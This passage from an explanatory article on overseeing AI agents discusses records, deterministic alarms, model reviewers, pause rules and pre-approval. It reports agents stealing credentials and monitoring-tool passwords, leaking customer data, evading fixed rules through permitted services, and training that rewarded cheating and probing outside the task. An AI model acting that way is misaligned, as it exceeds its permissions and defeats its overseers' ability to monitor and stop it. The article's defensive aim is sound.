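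A record can still be useful after it is too late to stop the run. Hugging Face used its reconstruction to work out which credentials the agents had taken and to establish that they had accessed only five datasets of customer content. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems outside their task. It can use this to change how it trains later models. These are good reasons to keep records, but neither use gives control over the agent that did the damage.

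### Remedies and their limits

Operators can keep records where the agent can't change them, for example by sending entries immediately to a separate system that only accepts additions. This would have made the copy of the message board more trustworthy. Operators also have to keep the monitoring tools and their passwords separate from the agents, which obtained them on 19 July. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of monitoring, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them to escape notice. These measures don't help if nobody reads the results or if staff respond as they did on 27 June.

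Deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule, should come before any check that relies on a model's judgement. For example, a program can raise an alarm whenever an isolated test machine contacts an outside address, or when the shop's agent pays someone who isn't on the owner's list of suppliers. If an event should never happen, almost every alarm about it deserves attention, so false alarms are much less of a problem.

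Fixed rules catch only what their writers anticipate. OpenAI's agents wrote many of their messages using ordinary permissions on a service they were allowed to use, so a rule against unauthorised access would not have caught those messages. A language model that reads the remaining records might notice such behaviour, and it would have far fewer records to judge.

Alarms are useful only if the person who receives them has the authority and the tools to stop a run. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds, and says it will define more clearly who can decide to pause or restart work.

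This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run. However, false alarms would also interrupt useful work. If each of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example led to a 30-minute pause, the pauses would total 5,000 hours. The rule is therefore practical only for alerts that are rarely false. It can also be too slow for a fast attack. On 11 July, an agent posted the stolen credentials on the message board 26 minutes after data first leaked from a Hugging Face machine.

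Requiring approval beforehand is the safest safeguard for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending confidential data to a stranger, because no one has to catch the problem and respond after the damage has begun. The reviewer can still misjudge a request, and is more likely to do so if approving harmless requests has become routine.

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, offers a compromise in which a second model reviews the tool calls that need special permissions. It can block a risky call or pass it to the user. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have stopped. Catching most dangerous actions may be enough when an attack takes many steps,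 because blocking one of them can end it, but it is much less reassuring when a single action does all the damage.

The shop's operator could easily combine these remedies. The harness could allow mailbox searches without asking, apply fixed rules to every payment, and wait for the owner's approval before it pays a new supplier or changes anyone's bank details. The owner would then have only a few requests a month to judge.
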